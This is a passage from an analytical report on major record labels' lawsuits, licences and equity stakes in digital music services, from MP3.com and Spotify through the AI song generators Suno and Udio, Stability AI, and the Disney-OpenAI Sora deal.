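The major labels sued MP3.com within days. In April 2000 Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the company's argument that moving music to a new medium was transformative and therefore fair use. He thought the service simply repackaged the recordings, and he gave weight to the labels' right to license such services themselves. Warner, BMG, EMI and Sony settled, reportedly for around $20 million each, and granted licences. Universal held out, and in September Rakoff set its damages at $25,000 per CD, a total of between $118 million and $250 million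 depending on how many CDs counted. Two months later Universal accepted $53.4 million, gave MP3.com a licence, and received a right to buy some of its shares.

Universal's parent company, Vivendi Universal, then bought MP3.com outright in 2001 for about $372 million, or $5 a share. Investors had paid $28 a share when the company went public two years earlier. Universal's lawsuit had helped lower the price, but internet shares were also collapsing at the time, and nothing on the public record suggests that Universal sued with a purchase in mind.

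Vivendi Universal used MP3.com's technology for the labels' own subscription services. At the end of 2003 it sold the MP3.com name to the technology publisher CNET, and the old site closed. Many thousands of musicians without record contracts lost a place where they had posted their songs. A label could have been comfortable with this without intending it, because many people expected the majors to weaken if unsigned musicians had a cheap way to find an audience.

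### MusicNet and pressplay

The majors also started their own services. Sony and Universal jointly owned pressplay. Warner, EMI and BMG owned MusicNet together with RealNetworks, an internet media company. Both services opened in December 2001, but neither covered all five majors. Pressplay offered music from Sony, Universal and EMI, and MusicNet offered music from Warner, BMG and EMI.

Subscribers could stream songs or download copies that they couldn't move to another computer or a portable player. Only pressplay's most expensive subscription let people burn songs to a CD, and it limited how many. Meanwhile, people could get unrestricted copies for free through programs such as KaZaA and Morpheus.

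Napster signed up as a MusicNet customer in June 2001, hoping to become a legal service. In February 2002, Judge Patel found that the contract barred Napster until March 2002 from taking licences directly from any of the five major labels, including Sony and Universal, which had no stake in MusicNet. She allowed Napster to look for evidence that the labels had misused their copyrights, but Napster went bankrupt before the question was settled. This is the clearest early example of a label-owned company using a contract to limit a competitor's access to music.

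The US Justice Department began investigating in the summer of 2001, before either service opened. In October it sent at least ten formal demands for documents to the labels and others, looking for signs of collusion to shut out start-ups, according to Stereophile's *Justice Department vs. Big Music*. The department closed the investigation on 23 December 2003 and gave its reasons in *Statement by Assistant Attorney General R. Hewitt Pate* (2003).

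One suspicion was that the labels had used the joint ventures to agree on the terms they would offer independent services. The department found that each label's licences differed a good deal from the others' and that each had its own approach to selling music online. The differences in licences are fairly direct evidence against this suspicion, since labels fixing terms together would probably have offered similar ones. Both ventures also had rules to stop the owners from seeing one another's confidential information, and these seemed to have worked.

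The department also considered whether the labels were holding back online music to protect their CD business. The labels owned the recordings behind more than 80% of the music sold in the United States, partly because they could promise artists promotion and distribution that could become cheap online. Investigators conceded that the poor quality of both services at launch gave this theory some support, but rejected it because the services later improved and the labels had by then licensed many others. By the end of 2003, at least five companies, including Apple, sold individual songs from broad catalogues.

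That reasoning is weaker. The market would have looked the same in December 2003 if the labels had stalled for two years and then given up. Sony and Universal had also sold pressplay to Roxio that spring, so part of the improvement came after they no longer owned it. The investigation may also have encouraged the labels to license more widely. The department saw confidential documents that may have settled the matter, but it warned readers against drawing broad conclusions from the case.

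Buyers of digital music then made the same argument in court, claiming in *Starr v. Sony BMG* that the majors had used the two ventures to set high prices and had later kept the wholesale price of a song at about 70 cents. They alleged that the labels did this partly through most-favoured-nation clauses, which promise one party terms at least as good as any other party gets. Such a clause lets a label agree to a common price without worrying that a competitor has secretly negotiated a better one. The buyers also alleged that the labels hid these clauses in side letters because they knew competition authorities would object.

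A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2008, but an appeals court revived it in January 2010. It held that the allegations, if true, plausibly suggested an agreement, and that the buyers did not have to rule out innocent explanations before they had seen any documents. In 2017 the trial judge refused to let the case proceed as a class action, which left each buyer with a claim worth very little. Internet News' *New Probe of Online Music Underway* describes a further federal inquiry into the pricing of songs sold online. Because the closing statement rests on secret evidence and the *Starr* ruling on untested allegations, neither settles whether the labels colluded.

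### YouTube's last weeks before Google

YouTube opened in 2005 and quickly filled with videos that used commercial recordings. In September 2006 Universal's chief executive, Doug Morris, publicly accused YouTube and the social network MySpace of infringing copyright and said they owed his company tens of millions of dollars. Warner signed a licence with YouTube the same month. Universal and Sony BMG (formed in 2004 when Sony and BMG merged their recorded music businesses) announced their own licences on 9 October, the day Google agreed to buy YouTube for $1.65 billion.

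Ten days later the New York Times reported that all three had quietly taken small stakes in YouTube as part of their licensing deals and could make up to $50 million in total from the sale. The companies did not publish the terms. If the report was right, within a few weeks they had used the threat of a lawsuit to get shares and then made money from them.

Universal sued the video sites Grouper and Bolt on 17 October 2006, MySpace in November and Veoh in 2007. Some people concluded that the labels had agreed to sue YouTube's competitors. The main source for this claim is an anonymous account that the entrepreneur Mark Cuban published on his blog at the end of October 2006. It alleged that the labels had wanted shares in YouTube because they would not have to split the shares with artists, and that the labels had promised to leave YouTube alone for a while and sue its rivals instead. Nobody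 has produced a document that confirms such a promise, and the claim remains disputed.

A simpler explanation is that Universal sued the unlicensed sites and not the licensed one. Morris had threatened MySpace and YouTube together before any stake was reported.

The shares also gave Universal very little reason to hurt YouTube's rivals. Google had already agreed on the price when Universal sued Grouper and Bolt, so weakening them could not raise the stake's value, except perhaps by making the sale more likely to close. After the sale closed in November, a label that kept its payment in Google stock would have owned a tiny fraction of a company worth more than $100 billion. Any link between the shares and the lawsuits would have to come from a promise, as the anonymous author claimed, rather than from a shareholder's ordinary incentives.

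The suits did a lot of damage, whatever the motive. Bolt went bankrupt in 2007. Veoh won in court because the judges held that it qualified for the legal protection given to sites that remove infringing material when notified, but it had run out of money by early 2010. Universal had also sued Veoh's investors, who sat on its board and helped direct its spending. The appeals court rejected that claim, finding that the investors had not done enough to be liable for what users uploaded. In this case at least, they were safer than Bertelsmann had been.

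YouTube's peace with the labels did not last. Warner pulled its videos from the site in December 2008 in a dispute over payment and did not return for about nine months.

### How the majors came to own part of Spotify

Spotify, a Swedish streaming service, launched in 2008 with licences, so the labels that took early stakes in it had no past infringement to settle. They could withhold the music Spotify needed, and Spotify had little cash. The Swedish press reported in 2009 that the major labels had paid less than €10,000 in total for their shares, which suggests that the shares were part of the payment for the licences.

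The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Music and streaming* (2022) put the record labels' initial stakes in Spotify at around 5%. Universal's stake grew to 7% when it bought EMI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal prevails in lawsuit alleging it owed artists $750m in Spotify royalties* (2023), and then shrank as Spotify issued new shares to other investors.

The labels' Spotify shares became easy to sell when the company went public in 2018. Warner sold all of its stake that year and Sony sold about half, while Universal waited. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026) details Universal's first sale and the earlier sales by Warner and Sony.

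| | What it sold | Proceeds | Artists' part | Paid to artists with unrecouped balances? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | About half of a 5.7% stake, 2018 | $768 million | About $250 million, shared with artists and distributed labels | Yes |
| Warner | Its whole stake, 2018 | $504 million | 25%, or $126 million | No, credited against the balance |
| Universal | Just under a sixth of its stake, first half of 2026 | $467 million | About $131 million, on an estimate by Music Business Worldwide | Promised |

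The last column matters to musicians because a label usually pays an artist an advance and keeps the artist's royalties until they have covered it. Until then, the artist's account is unrecouped. Suppose an artist still has $100,000 to earn back and is due $20,000 from the sale of Spotify shares. Under Sony's policy, the artist gets the $20,000 in cash, while under Warner's it goes toward the advance, so the artist gets nothing for now and has $80,000 left to earn back.

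Universal's promise goes back to the singer Taylor Swift. When she signed with the company in November 2018, she announced that she had asked it to pay its artists from any sale of its Spotify shares, regardless of their balances with the label. She said this condition "meant more to me than any other deal point". Because several labels were competing to sign her, she had the bargaining power to secure this for everyone on Universal's roster, which most of those artists lacked.

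Universal owned 3.1% of Spotify at the end of 2025, a stake worth €3.2 billion. In April 2026 it announced that it would sell half to fund buybacks of its own shares. Three weeks earlier, the investment firm Pershing Square had made a takeover bid for Universal and proposed selling the entire stake, but Universal's board had already authorised the half-sale in March, according to a company statement in TheWrap's *Universal Music Group to Sell Half of Its Spotify Stake* (2026). Universal finished the buybacks in September, as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG has now bought back nearly €1 billion of its shares* (2026) reports, although in early August it still had about $1 billion of Spotify shares left to sell under the plan. Universal probably did not rely on its stake to steer Spotify, since it was willing to sell half of it to fund buybacks.

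Universal has not said what share of the proceeds artists will get, or when. The 28% used in Music Business Worldwide's estimate comes from figures in Pershing Square's proposal.

### The Black Sheep lawsuit

Andres Titus and William McLean, who perform as the rap duo Black Sheep, sued Universal in January 2023 on behalf of its artists. They alleged that in 2008 Universal had accepted lower royalties from Spotify in return for shares, the exchange that theory suggests a label and a digital service would both prefer. Their 1990 contract promised them half of the label's "net receipts" from their recordings, so they wanted half of the shares or the equivalent in cash. They estimated the shortfall for all of Universal's artists at about $750 million. Universal called the claims "patently false and absurd".

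Judge Jennifer Rochon dismissed the case on 20 November 2023, and the *Judgment* (2023) of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York also refused the duo permission to file an amended complaint. She gave several reasons:

- The contract allowed two years to sue over a breach, and the alleged breach was 15 years old. Counting from Spotify's stock market listing in 2018 did not help, because that was more than two years ago as well.
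- "Net receipts" meant money attributable solely to the duo's own recordings. Universal had received its shares for access to a whole catalogue, so no particular artist's recordings had earned them.
- The contract left it to Universal to decide how to exploit the recordings, so accepting a lower royalty did not break it.

Complete Music Update's *New York judge dismisses Black Sheep lawsuit on Universal's Spotify equity* adds that the claim would have failed even if the duo had limited it to royalties due in the two years before they sued.

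At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would then win. Rochon therefore never decided whether Universal had taken shares in place of royalties. Her ruling may be worse for artists, because it means Universal could have done so without owing the duo anything. Contracts vary, but the same would be true under any contract that pays only on income from an artist's own recordings. Artists have received money from Spotify shares mostly through policies the labels chose under pressure from publicity and from Swift.

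### What the UK authority found

The Competition and Markets Authority studied music streaming for most of 2022. It had the power to demand contracts and internal papers, and it gathered many of them. But its report's account of the majors' shareholdings mostly repeats what they told it. All three said they had never had undue influence over the strategy or operations of Spotify or the other streaming services in which they held small interests. Sony added that its investments were too small to win it better terms, and that they helped new services that could not otherwise offer the financial guarantees a label wants.

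The majors had obvious reasons to say this, but it is plausible for stakes this small. A label influences a streaming service mainly through its catalogue, and the three majors' recordings earned 73% of what the largest services paid out for recorded music in the UK in 2021. Sony did not need shares to get favourable terms from Spotify. Their 2011 contract, which the technology site The Verge published in 2015, promised Sony up to $42.5 million in advances over three years and a most-favoured-nation clause.

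The authority decided not to open a full market investigation. During the consultation, all three majors and two other organisations supported that decision, while 50 respondents opposed it. The authority rejected Universal's argument that the competition concerns were trivial, but said it could see no intervention likely to help listeners or musicians enough to justify a long and costly inquiry.

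It also found no sign that the majors were making persistently excessive profits in the UK, though it could not calculate a reliable figure for Universal. The calculation covered the labels' UK recording businesses and excluded gains from selling assets, so it would not have included a windfall from Spotify stock.

### Owners and non-owners compared

The foreclosure model roughly explains why the majors never tried to make Spotify the only legal streaming service. With a 5% stake, a label gains by refusing to license a rival only if Spotify's value rises by more than $20 for every dollar the label loses in fees. At Universal's 3.1%, the figure is about $32. Apple, Amazon and YouTube pay the labels large sums, so refusing them would have been very expensive. Universal instead signed new agreements with Amazon in December 2024, Spotify in January 2025 and YouTube in October 2025, all while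 it owned Spotify shares (Music Business Worldwide, *UMG has a new YouTube deal that includes guardrails around AI*, 2025).

Warner offers a partial comparison, because it sold all of its Spotify shares in 2018, while Sony sold only about half of its holding that year and Universal sold none until 2026. There is little sign that Warner has since drifted away from the other two, as it should have if shares made a label noticeably more loyal to Spotify. Titmuss's *Declaration of Richard Titmuss in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Default Judgment* lists all three labels as plaintiffs alongside Spotify in a 2026 lawsuit against the pirate library Anna's Archive, which Warner joined despite no longer owning shares. But the comparison covers only three companies, all of which want pirates shut down, and it would miss subtler effects, such as a slightly lower fee for Spotify or a slower negotiation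 with a newcomer.

The earlier cases are harder still to interpret. Labels had full or joint control of MP3.com, pressplay and MusicNet, and those services either closed or began with restrictions that put customers off. The labels held small stakes in Spotify, did not control it, and licensed its rivals freely. This difference may reflect the labels' finances as well as their control. They built pressplay when CDs were still very profitable, and took their Spotify shares after years of falling sales, when they badly needed a legal service to succeed. They might have licensed Spotify and its competitors just as widely without owning shares, and crippled pressplay even if someone else had owned it.

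These cases show that a label can sue a company and then buy it cheaply, that its partner can end up in court with the other labels, and that a label can receive shares its artists have no contractual right to. Finding out how often a stake changes a label's behaviour would require the licence offers that each label made and refused, with dates and prices, from before and after it became an owner. The Justice Department and the UK authority have each seen some of those documents, but neither has published them.

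## Music companies' settlements, licences and shares in AI firms, 2024 to 2026

Each major label's small early stake in Spotify was eventually worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the labels had good reason to want shares in the next kind of music service. In 2025 they reportedly asked for shares in Suno and Udio, two AI song generators they were suing. Universal has since settled with Udio, and Warner with both, but no label has confirmed that it received shares in a settlement. The major labels do own shares in Stability AI, which they had never sued, but they bought them in an ordinary funding round.

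### The lawsuits and the request for shares

Suno and Udio turn a short written description into a finished song. Former Google DeepMind researchers built Udio and launched it in April 2024 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June the major record labels sued both companies, and the labels' trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America, coordinated the cases. The labels accused the companies of copying songs by Taylor Swift, BTS, Lady Gaga and many others to train their generators. According to Storyboard18's *Universal Music Group reaches settlement with AI firm Udio*, the labels warned that the generators could "directly compete with, cheapen, and ultimately drown out" human artistry. Suno and Udio answered that their copying was fair use.

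Universal's complaint against Udio included examples of generated songs that closely resembled Universal's own. Newsday describes one example, in which the prompt was "my tempting 1964 girl smokey sing hitsville soul pop". The complaint alleged that the song Udio produced had the same chords as the Temptations' "My Girl" and a very similar melody. The example suggests that Udio had trained on the song, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users got near-copies, because whoever wrote the prompt was obviously trying to reproduce "My Girl".

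In September 2025 the labels added a claim that Udio had illegally taken recordings from YouTube. US law forbids people to break digital locks that control access to a work. Udio replied that YouTube's measures control only copying, since anyone can watch the videos, and that the law doesn't forbid getting around copy controls. On 24 October the labels' lawyers said this argument had "fatal flaws", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. The new claim put more pressure on Udio because Udio might have won on fair use and still lost on this claim.

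By then the two sides had been negotiating for months. On 1 June 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels in Talks to Settle Fights With AI Firms Udio, Suno* (2025) reported that the major labels wanted licence fees and a small amount of equity in both companies. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks and covers only what the labels were asking for at the time. The companies have not said what became of the request.

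### Universal and Udio

Universal settled with Udio on 29 October 2025. In the joint announcement, Universal Music Group (2025) called the settlement "compensatory", so Udio presumably paid something for its past copying, but the companies did not give an amount. Udio also took licences for Universal's recordings and publishing catalogue (the rights in the songs themselves). The companies planned a subscription service for 2026 with a model trained on licensed music. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, said people would be able to remix their favourite songs and combine styles.

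In the meantime, Udio kept its existing service open as a "walled garden", where users could still make and play songs but could no longer take them off the platform. Udio also promised filters and fingerprinting, which checks audio against a database of known recordings.

The end of downloads took effect immediately and surprised paying customers. Newsday found Reddit users who felt betrayed, and many who vowed to cancel their subscriptions. One accused Universal of taking away "our democratic download freedoms". Forums attract the angriest customers, so these posts are weak evidence of how many people left. But anyone who had subscribed to publish or keep their songs had lost the main thing they were paying for, and Sanchez said the new service would not offer downloads either.

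The new service may have been slow to arrive. In September 2026 Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, wrote to staff about revenue that would come as Udio and other partners launched their platforms, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*.

Neither Universal nor Udio has disclosed whether Universal owns any of Udio. The announcement did not mention shares. It named backers including Andreessen Horowitz, Redpoint and the musician will.i.am, but no record label, although the list ended with "many others". In its results for 2025, Universal Music Group described its arrangement with Udio as an agreement, while it listed a "significant minority investment" in Excel Entertainment, an Indian film studio. Universal would probably also have told shareholders about a large stake in Udio, but it might well have left out a small one, and the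 major labels had reportedly asked for small stakes.

### Warner settles with both

Warner announced three AI deals in a week. Two came on 19 November 2025, when it started a partnership with Stability AI and, an hour later, settled with Udio. The Udio deal covers both recordings and publishing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025), and Udio again promised models trained on licensed music. Here too, the companies have not disclosed whether Warner received any shares.

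Six days later Warner settled with Suno, the larger of the two generators. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* reports that, under the deal, Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones. Free users could play and share their songs but not download them. Subscribers would get a limited number of downloads each month and could pay for more. Suno also bought Warner's concert-finding service, Songkick.

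Suno had just raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion, about five times what it had been worth when the majors reportedly asked for shares. This probably made Suno less likely to pay in shares, because it now had plenty of cash and its existing owners had more to lose by giving shares away. Suno named Menlo Ventures, Nvidia's venture arm, Hallwood Media, Lightspeed and Matrix as investors in that round, but none of the majors.

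Suno could also have paid Warner Music Group for Songkick with stock. Warner's *Quarterly Report* (2026), which covers October to December 2025, shows $10 million in cash from selling businesses and a $5 million loss on the sales. It also shows about $8 million of non-cash items, which combine purchases of music rights with payments Warner received in forms other than cash. Neither the accounts nor their notes mention Suno or Songkick. Even if the whole $8 million had been Suno stock, it would have been only about 0.3% of the company. Any shares Suno gave for the licence rather than for Songkick might appear elsewhere in the accounts.

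The licence could be worth much more than that. Lazarus (2026), in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music*, puts Suno's annual revenue at about $300 million and its paying subscribers at 2 million. If Warner received a tenth of that revenue, it would get $30 million a year. The actual percentage is secret, but Warner's finance chief, Armin Zerza, told investors to expect a material contribution to sales and profit starting in the financial year that began in October 2026, according to Music In Africa's *Warner Music Group reports Q4 revenue growth as net income declines*.

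Shares would also have gained value. Suno raised another $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion. If a label had received 1% of Suno when the company was worth $500 million, its shares would have grown from $5 million to about $45 million by then, after allowing for the new shares Suno issued in between. But a 10% royalty on annual revenue of $300 million would produce $60 million in two years, and shares are harder to turn into cash.

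### Klay's licences from all three majors

The start-up Klay Vision licensed music from the majors instead of fighting them in court. According to the law firm CMS, which cites the news site Semafor, Klay was the first AI start-up to announce deals with Universal, Warner and Sony, which all gave it access to their catalogues for training. Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, told investors that Klay's model is "trained entirely on licensed music", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more*.

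Klay's ownership is as unclear as Udio's. In its 2025 results, Universal again mentions only an agreement. The amount Klay pays and any shares it may have issued are undisclosed.

Universal licensed Klay and Udio, which both want to sell subscriptions to music fans, and Warner licensed those two and Suno. These licences are evidence against the idea that each label would pick one AI firm and deny its music to the others. But a licence is of little use to a start-up if the fees are too high for it to make a profit, and outsiders cannot compare what each firm pays. Klay also had less to offer users than Suno did. In a September 2026 note, Kyncl named Klay and Udio as partners whose platforms would bring in money later.

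### Suno's licensed models

Suno launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026 and retired the old ones the same day. It said it had developed v6 with Warner, BMG (Bertelsmann's music company) and Believe, a French distributor of independent artists' music. Believe had announced its licence a day earlier. The terms of both deals are private, including whether either company received shares.

Suno trained v6 from scratch on different data from that used for its earlier models, according to its product chief, Jack Brody, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). It used music licensed from its partners and information about its users' preferences, but nothing from Universal or Sony, which are still suing it over the earlier models. Suno gets the preference data by making two versions of every song a user requests and recording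 signs of which one the user liked better.

The preference data probably carries something over from the old models. Those models made the songs until September, so much of the data must come from comparisons between their songs. Suno says the data does not include audio that users uploaded, but it hasn't said whether v6 also learned from the generated songs being compared. If it did, some of what the old models learned from unlicensed recordings could have passed into the new ones, even though Suno never used those recordings again. Either way, Suno learned what listeners want by running a popular service for more than two years on models that Universal and Sony say it built illegally. A newcomer that waited for licences would not have that knowledge.

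Retiring a model is also a weaker remedy than the one in *Bartz*, where Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files. Warner and Suno announced that the public would lose access to the old models, but not that Suno would delete those models or the recordings used to train them.

Brody called v6 more capable and better in quality than earlier versions, a claim Suno has an obvious interest in making. If this is roughly right, a song generator can do well without the catalogues of the two largest record companies, and neither Universal nor Sony alone could keep an established company out of the market by refusing it a licence. Brody said the partnerships are meant to let Suno build new products with artists and labels, and that it was wrong to think of them as a way of acquiring training data. A product that lets fans remix a particular star's songs needs the cooperation of that star's label.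 A label's refusal would therefore hurt Suno less in general song generation than in the remixing services the industry hopes to sell next.

### The majors buy shares in Stability AI

Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, is the clearest case of the majors owning part of an AI developer. On 25 August 2026, Stability AI (2026) announced that it had raised $76 million and named Universal, Warner and Sony among its new investors. The new investors also included the video game publisher Electronic Arts, the chipmaker AMD's venture arm and the investment firm Pacific Alliance Ventures. Five existing backers, including the technology investor Sean Parker and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, invested more.

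Universal had been working with Stability on professional music tools since October 2025, and Warner since November 2025. Electronic Arts had a deal to build models on its own catalogue. All three were therefore customers or partners before they became owners. Sony is listed as an investor but not as a strategic partner, and The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA* notes that it had announced no comparable partnership. Sony's stake looks more like a purely financial investment, or a first step towards a product deal it has not announced.

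Stability disclosed neither its valuation nor how much each investor paid, so the size of each stake is not public. If the company were worth $1 billion after the round, the whole $76 million would have bought 7.6% of it, shared among at least 11 investors. At a valuation of $500 million, it would have bought about 15%. In either case, each label probably holds a few per cent at most.

None of the majors appears to have gained a vote on the board either. Stability lists five directors: its chief executive Prem Akkaraju, Parker, the film director James Cameron and two venture investors. A label could still have negotiated other rights that companies rarely announce. Universal and Warner will also learn about Stability's plans by developing tools with it, whether or not they own shares.

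The majors seem to have paid money for the shares in this purchase, so it does not raise the question, as a settlement in shares does, of whether a label gave up royalties it would have had to split with its artists. They could still have accepted a lower licence fee in return for a better price on the shares, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

Stability still faced copyright claims in other parts of its business when the majors invested, as The Next Web points out. The labels therefore own part of a company that other rights holders accuse of the same kind of conduct the labels have been suing over. A label with a 1% stake would lose $1 million on its shares if Stability had to pay $100 million in damages. A precedent that made every AI developer pay for training material would be worth far more than that to a large label, so the investment gives it very little reason to side with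 Stability on the law. Warner and Sony sued Anthropic for copyright infringement in the same month that they bought the Stability shares.

The major labels' treatment of Suno does not seem to depend on their shares in Stability, which makes competing music tools. All three own part of Stability, yet Warner has licensed Suno while Universal and Sony are suing it. Universal and Sony sued two years before they became Stability shareholders, and Warner licensed Suno nine months before it invested. Whether Warner renews the licence on similar terms will therefore be a better test of whether its stake affects how it treats Suno.

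Warner Music Group went further in June 2026, when it agreed to buy all of Sureel AI, a smaller company that makes software for tracing how AI models use pieces of music. The purchase would give Warner full control of a supplier to AI developers and rights holders, rather than a song generator.

| Music or games company | AI firm | Date | Licence or partnership | Shares | Product limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
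| Universal | Udio | 29 October 2025 | Recordings and publishing, with a settlement | Reportedly sought; outcome undisclosed | No downloads; closed platform; filters |
| Warner | Udio | 19 November 2025 | Recordings and publishing, with a settlement | Reportedly sought; outcome undisclosed | Same closed platform |
| Warner | Suno | 25 November 2025 | Licensed models, with a settlement | Reportedly sought; outcome undisclosed | No free downloads; monthly caps for subscribers |
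| Universal, Warner and Sony | Klay | By late 2025 | Catalogues for training | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| BMG | Suno | By September 2026 | Licence; terms private | Undisclosed | Suno's caps |
| Believe | Suno | 8 September 2026 | Licence; terms private | Undisclosed | Suno's caps |
| Universal | Stability AI | October 2025; shares August 2026 | Joint development of music tools | Confirmed; size undisclosed | None announced |
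| Warner | Stability AI | November 2025; shares August 2026 | Joint development of music tools | Confirmed; size undisclosed | None announced |
| Sony | Stability AI | August 2026 | None announced | Confirmed; size undisclosed | None announced |
| Electronic Arts | Stability AI | Before August 2026; shares August 2026 | Models built on its own catalogue | Confirmed; size undisclosed | None announced |
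| Warner | Sureel AI | June 2026 | None; purchase of the company | Confirmed; whole company | Not applicable |

### What the download limits do

Labels care about downloads because of how streaming services pay. A service such as Spotify sets aside part of its revenue and divides most of it according to how often people play each recording. If AI songs got 1% of the plays on a service that paid out $1 billion a year, everyone else would lose up to $10 million. Lazarus reports that people generate 7 million songs a day on Suno. If they uploaded one in a hundred, streaming services would receive 70,000 new recordings a day, although hardly anyone would listen to most of them. SiliconANGLE (2025) read Suno's limits as an attempt to reduce such uploads. Universal told its shareholders that it had negotiated terms with streaming platforms to stop "AI slop" from diluting its artists' royalties.

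How much the limits matter to users depends on what they do with their songs. Amy Wu Martin, who led Menlo Ventures' investment in Suno, told Lazarus that she makes songs for her son and that many people create music just for their own enjoyment. They can still do this inside the app. People who want background music for a video, or who release songs on Spotify, need a file. Under Suno's rules they have to subscribe and may have to pay extra, and under Udio's they have to use another service. They also become more dependent on the company, because a song they can't download may disappear if the service closes or changes its rules again.

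Suno's limits are much looser than Udio's, and Suno had more bargaining power. Udio settled first and gave up downloads, while Suno, which had recently raised $250 million when it settled, kept them for subscribers. Wu Martin said Suno had grown fourfold since her firm invested in late 2025. That suggests the deal with Warner did not drive many people away, but it doesn't prove that customers tolerate caps, since Suno introduced them only some time after the settlement.

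These rules initially give unlicensed AI firms an opportunity to offer unlimited downloads and attract the users who leave Udio. The rules burden licensed firms but not their unlicensed competitors, whereas the usual worry is that incumbents will burden newcomers. In describing its strategy, Stability wrote that artist-friendly AI would succeed only if a licensed platform gave people a better experience than an unlicensed one, according to The Next Web.

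Unlicensed firms keep that advantage only while they can stay in business and their users have somewhere to publish the songs. Lawsuits threaten to close these firms, and streaming services could refuse songs from unlicensed generators. Once a firm like Suno has accepted limits of its own, it has a reason to welcome both the lawsuits and the refusals.

eWeek's *Warner Music Ends Legal Battle With AI Firm Suno* suggested that labels might start pressing other AI platforms to accept restrictions similar to Suno's. If all three majors insisted on them, a small newcomer seeking a licence could not win customers by giving them more freedom over the songs they make, and would have to compete on quality or price against firms with far more money. The restrictions would then protect the existing licensed services from one kind of competition, even if the labels had only meant to protect their royalties.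 The contracts are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them includes a most-favoured-nation clause, which could spread one label's restrictions to the other labels' contracts.

The majors do not apply the same rule to every AI company, as Stability shows. In May 2026 Stability released Stable Audio 3.0, a family of music models that people can download and run on their own computers. The majors bought shares in the company three months later. Stability says it trained the models entirely on licensed data, but its announcement of the funding round did not name the licensors. The majors may be more relaxed about downloads when a model has not learned from their own recordings, or when its customers are mostly professional musicians. Any limit is also harder to enforce once the model is on somebody else's computer.

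### Artists' consent and payment

The labels ask artists for permission for some uses of AI but not others. Grainge told Universal's staff, in a memo described by Complete Music Update, that the company would seek specific consent from artists before an AI product imitated their voices, and from songwriters before one made new songs using elements of their existing ones. Both rules probably apply to Udio's planned service. But the majors had so far resisted calls to get explicit consent before licensing music for general training.

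Warner's deal with Suno seems to make the same distinction. The companies promised artists and songwriters control over the use of their "names, images, likenesses, voices, and compositions" in new AI-generated music. The promise covers the model's output, and the list does not include recordings. Neither company said that artists could keep their music out of the training data, and CMS writes that Suno will train on licensed Warner content. A Warner singer can presumably stop Suno's users from imitating her voice, but she may be unable to keep her albums out of v6's training data.

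For many musicians, training matters more than the use of their voices and likenesses. A song generator rarely needs to imitate a particular session guitarist or little-known singer, because it can learn from thousands of them and produce songs that compete with their work without sounding like any one of them. An opt-in for voices and likenesses is therefore valuable mainly to stars whose fans want to hear them.

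The labels can reply that asking everyone would be impractical. Warner's publishing business alone represents more than 190,000 songwriters and composers, and many songs have several writers, any of whom might be hard to find. Waiting for all of them to agree could delay a licence for years, while unlicensed generators kept operating. This is a good argument against requiring every artist's signature before training starts, but a weaker one against letting artists opt out, because only those who objected would need to act.

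It is also unclear how the money will be shared. Kyncl told his staff that Warner's artists and songwriters would receive part of the revenue from Suno's subscribers, but not how much they would get or how Warner would divide it. Complete Music Update notes that music companies usually disclose very little about how the money from their big digital deals is split between recordings and songs, or between labels and artists. AI makes the division harder because thousands of recordings may each have slightly influenced a song Suno generates, whereas a streaming service can record exactly which track it played.

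Warner bought Sureel partly to deal with this problem. According to ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026), Sureel breaks a work into its elements, records how AI models use them, and tracks voice clones and imitations of an artist's style. Warner says Sureel will keep running as an independent platform for the whole industry. If Sureel becomes the standard way to divide AI royalties, Warner will own the company that measures how much its competitors earn. Warner could also learn which catalogues AI developers find most useful before it negotiates with them. Universal or Sony could not safely rely on Sureel without rules to keep their confidential information from Warner, like the ones MusicNet and pressplay had for their owners.

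## Film studios and news publishers: licences, a failed investment and a dropped film

The best-known attempt outside music to combine a licence with shares was a deal between Disney and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced on 11 December 2025. OpenAI ended it on 24 March 2026, apparently before Disney had bought any shares.

### What Disney and OpenAI planned

The deal centred on Sora, an OpenAI app that made short videos from written descriptions. The three-year licence that Disney announced would have let users put more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars into Sora videos and ChatGPT images. All were animated characters, masked characters or creatures, such as Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Groot. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices, so Disney could probably grant it without asking many performers for permission.

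Disney would also have shown a selection of the videos on its streaming service, bought access to OpenAI's models for its own products, and given ChatGPT to its employees. It would have invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received warrants to buy more shares. Disney had not sued OpenAI, so the agreement was not a settlement. Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, said AI video was going to happen regardless and that "we'd rather participate" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Bob Iger says Disney’s $1 billion deal with OpenAI is an ‘opportunity’*).

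According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), OpenAI was to pay for its licence to Disney's characters entirely in warrants. Disney would presumably have paid $1 billion in cash for its OpenAI shares. If so, the only cash to change hands at the start would have gone from Disney to OpenAI. Anyone contractually entitled to part of Disney's licence income would have had no cash fee to claim from, much like the musicians who sued Universal over its Spotify shares.

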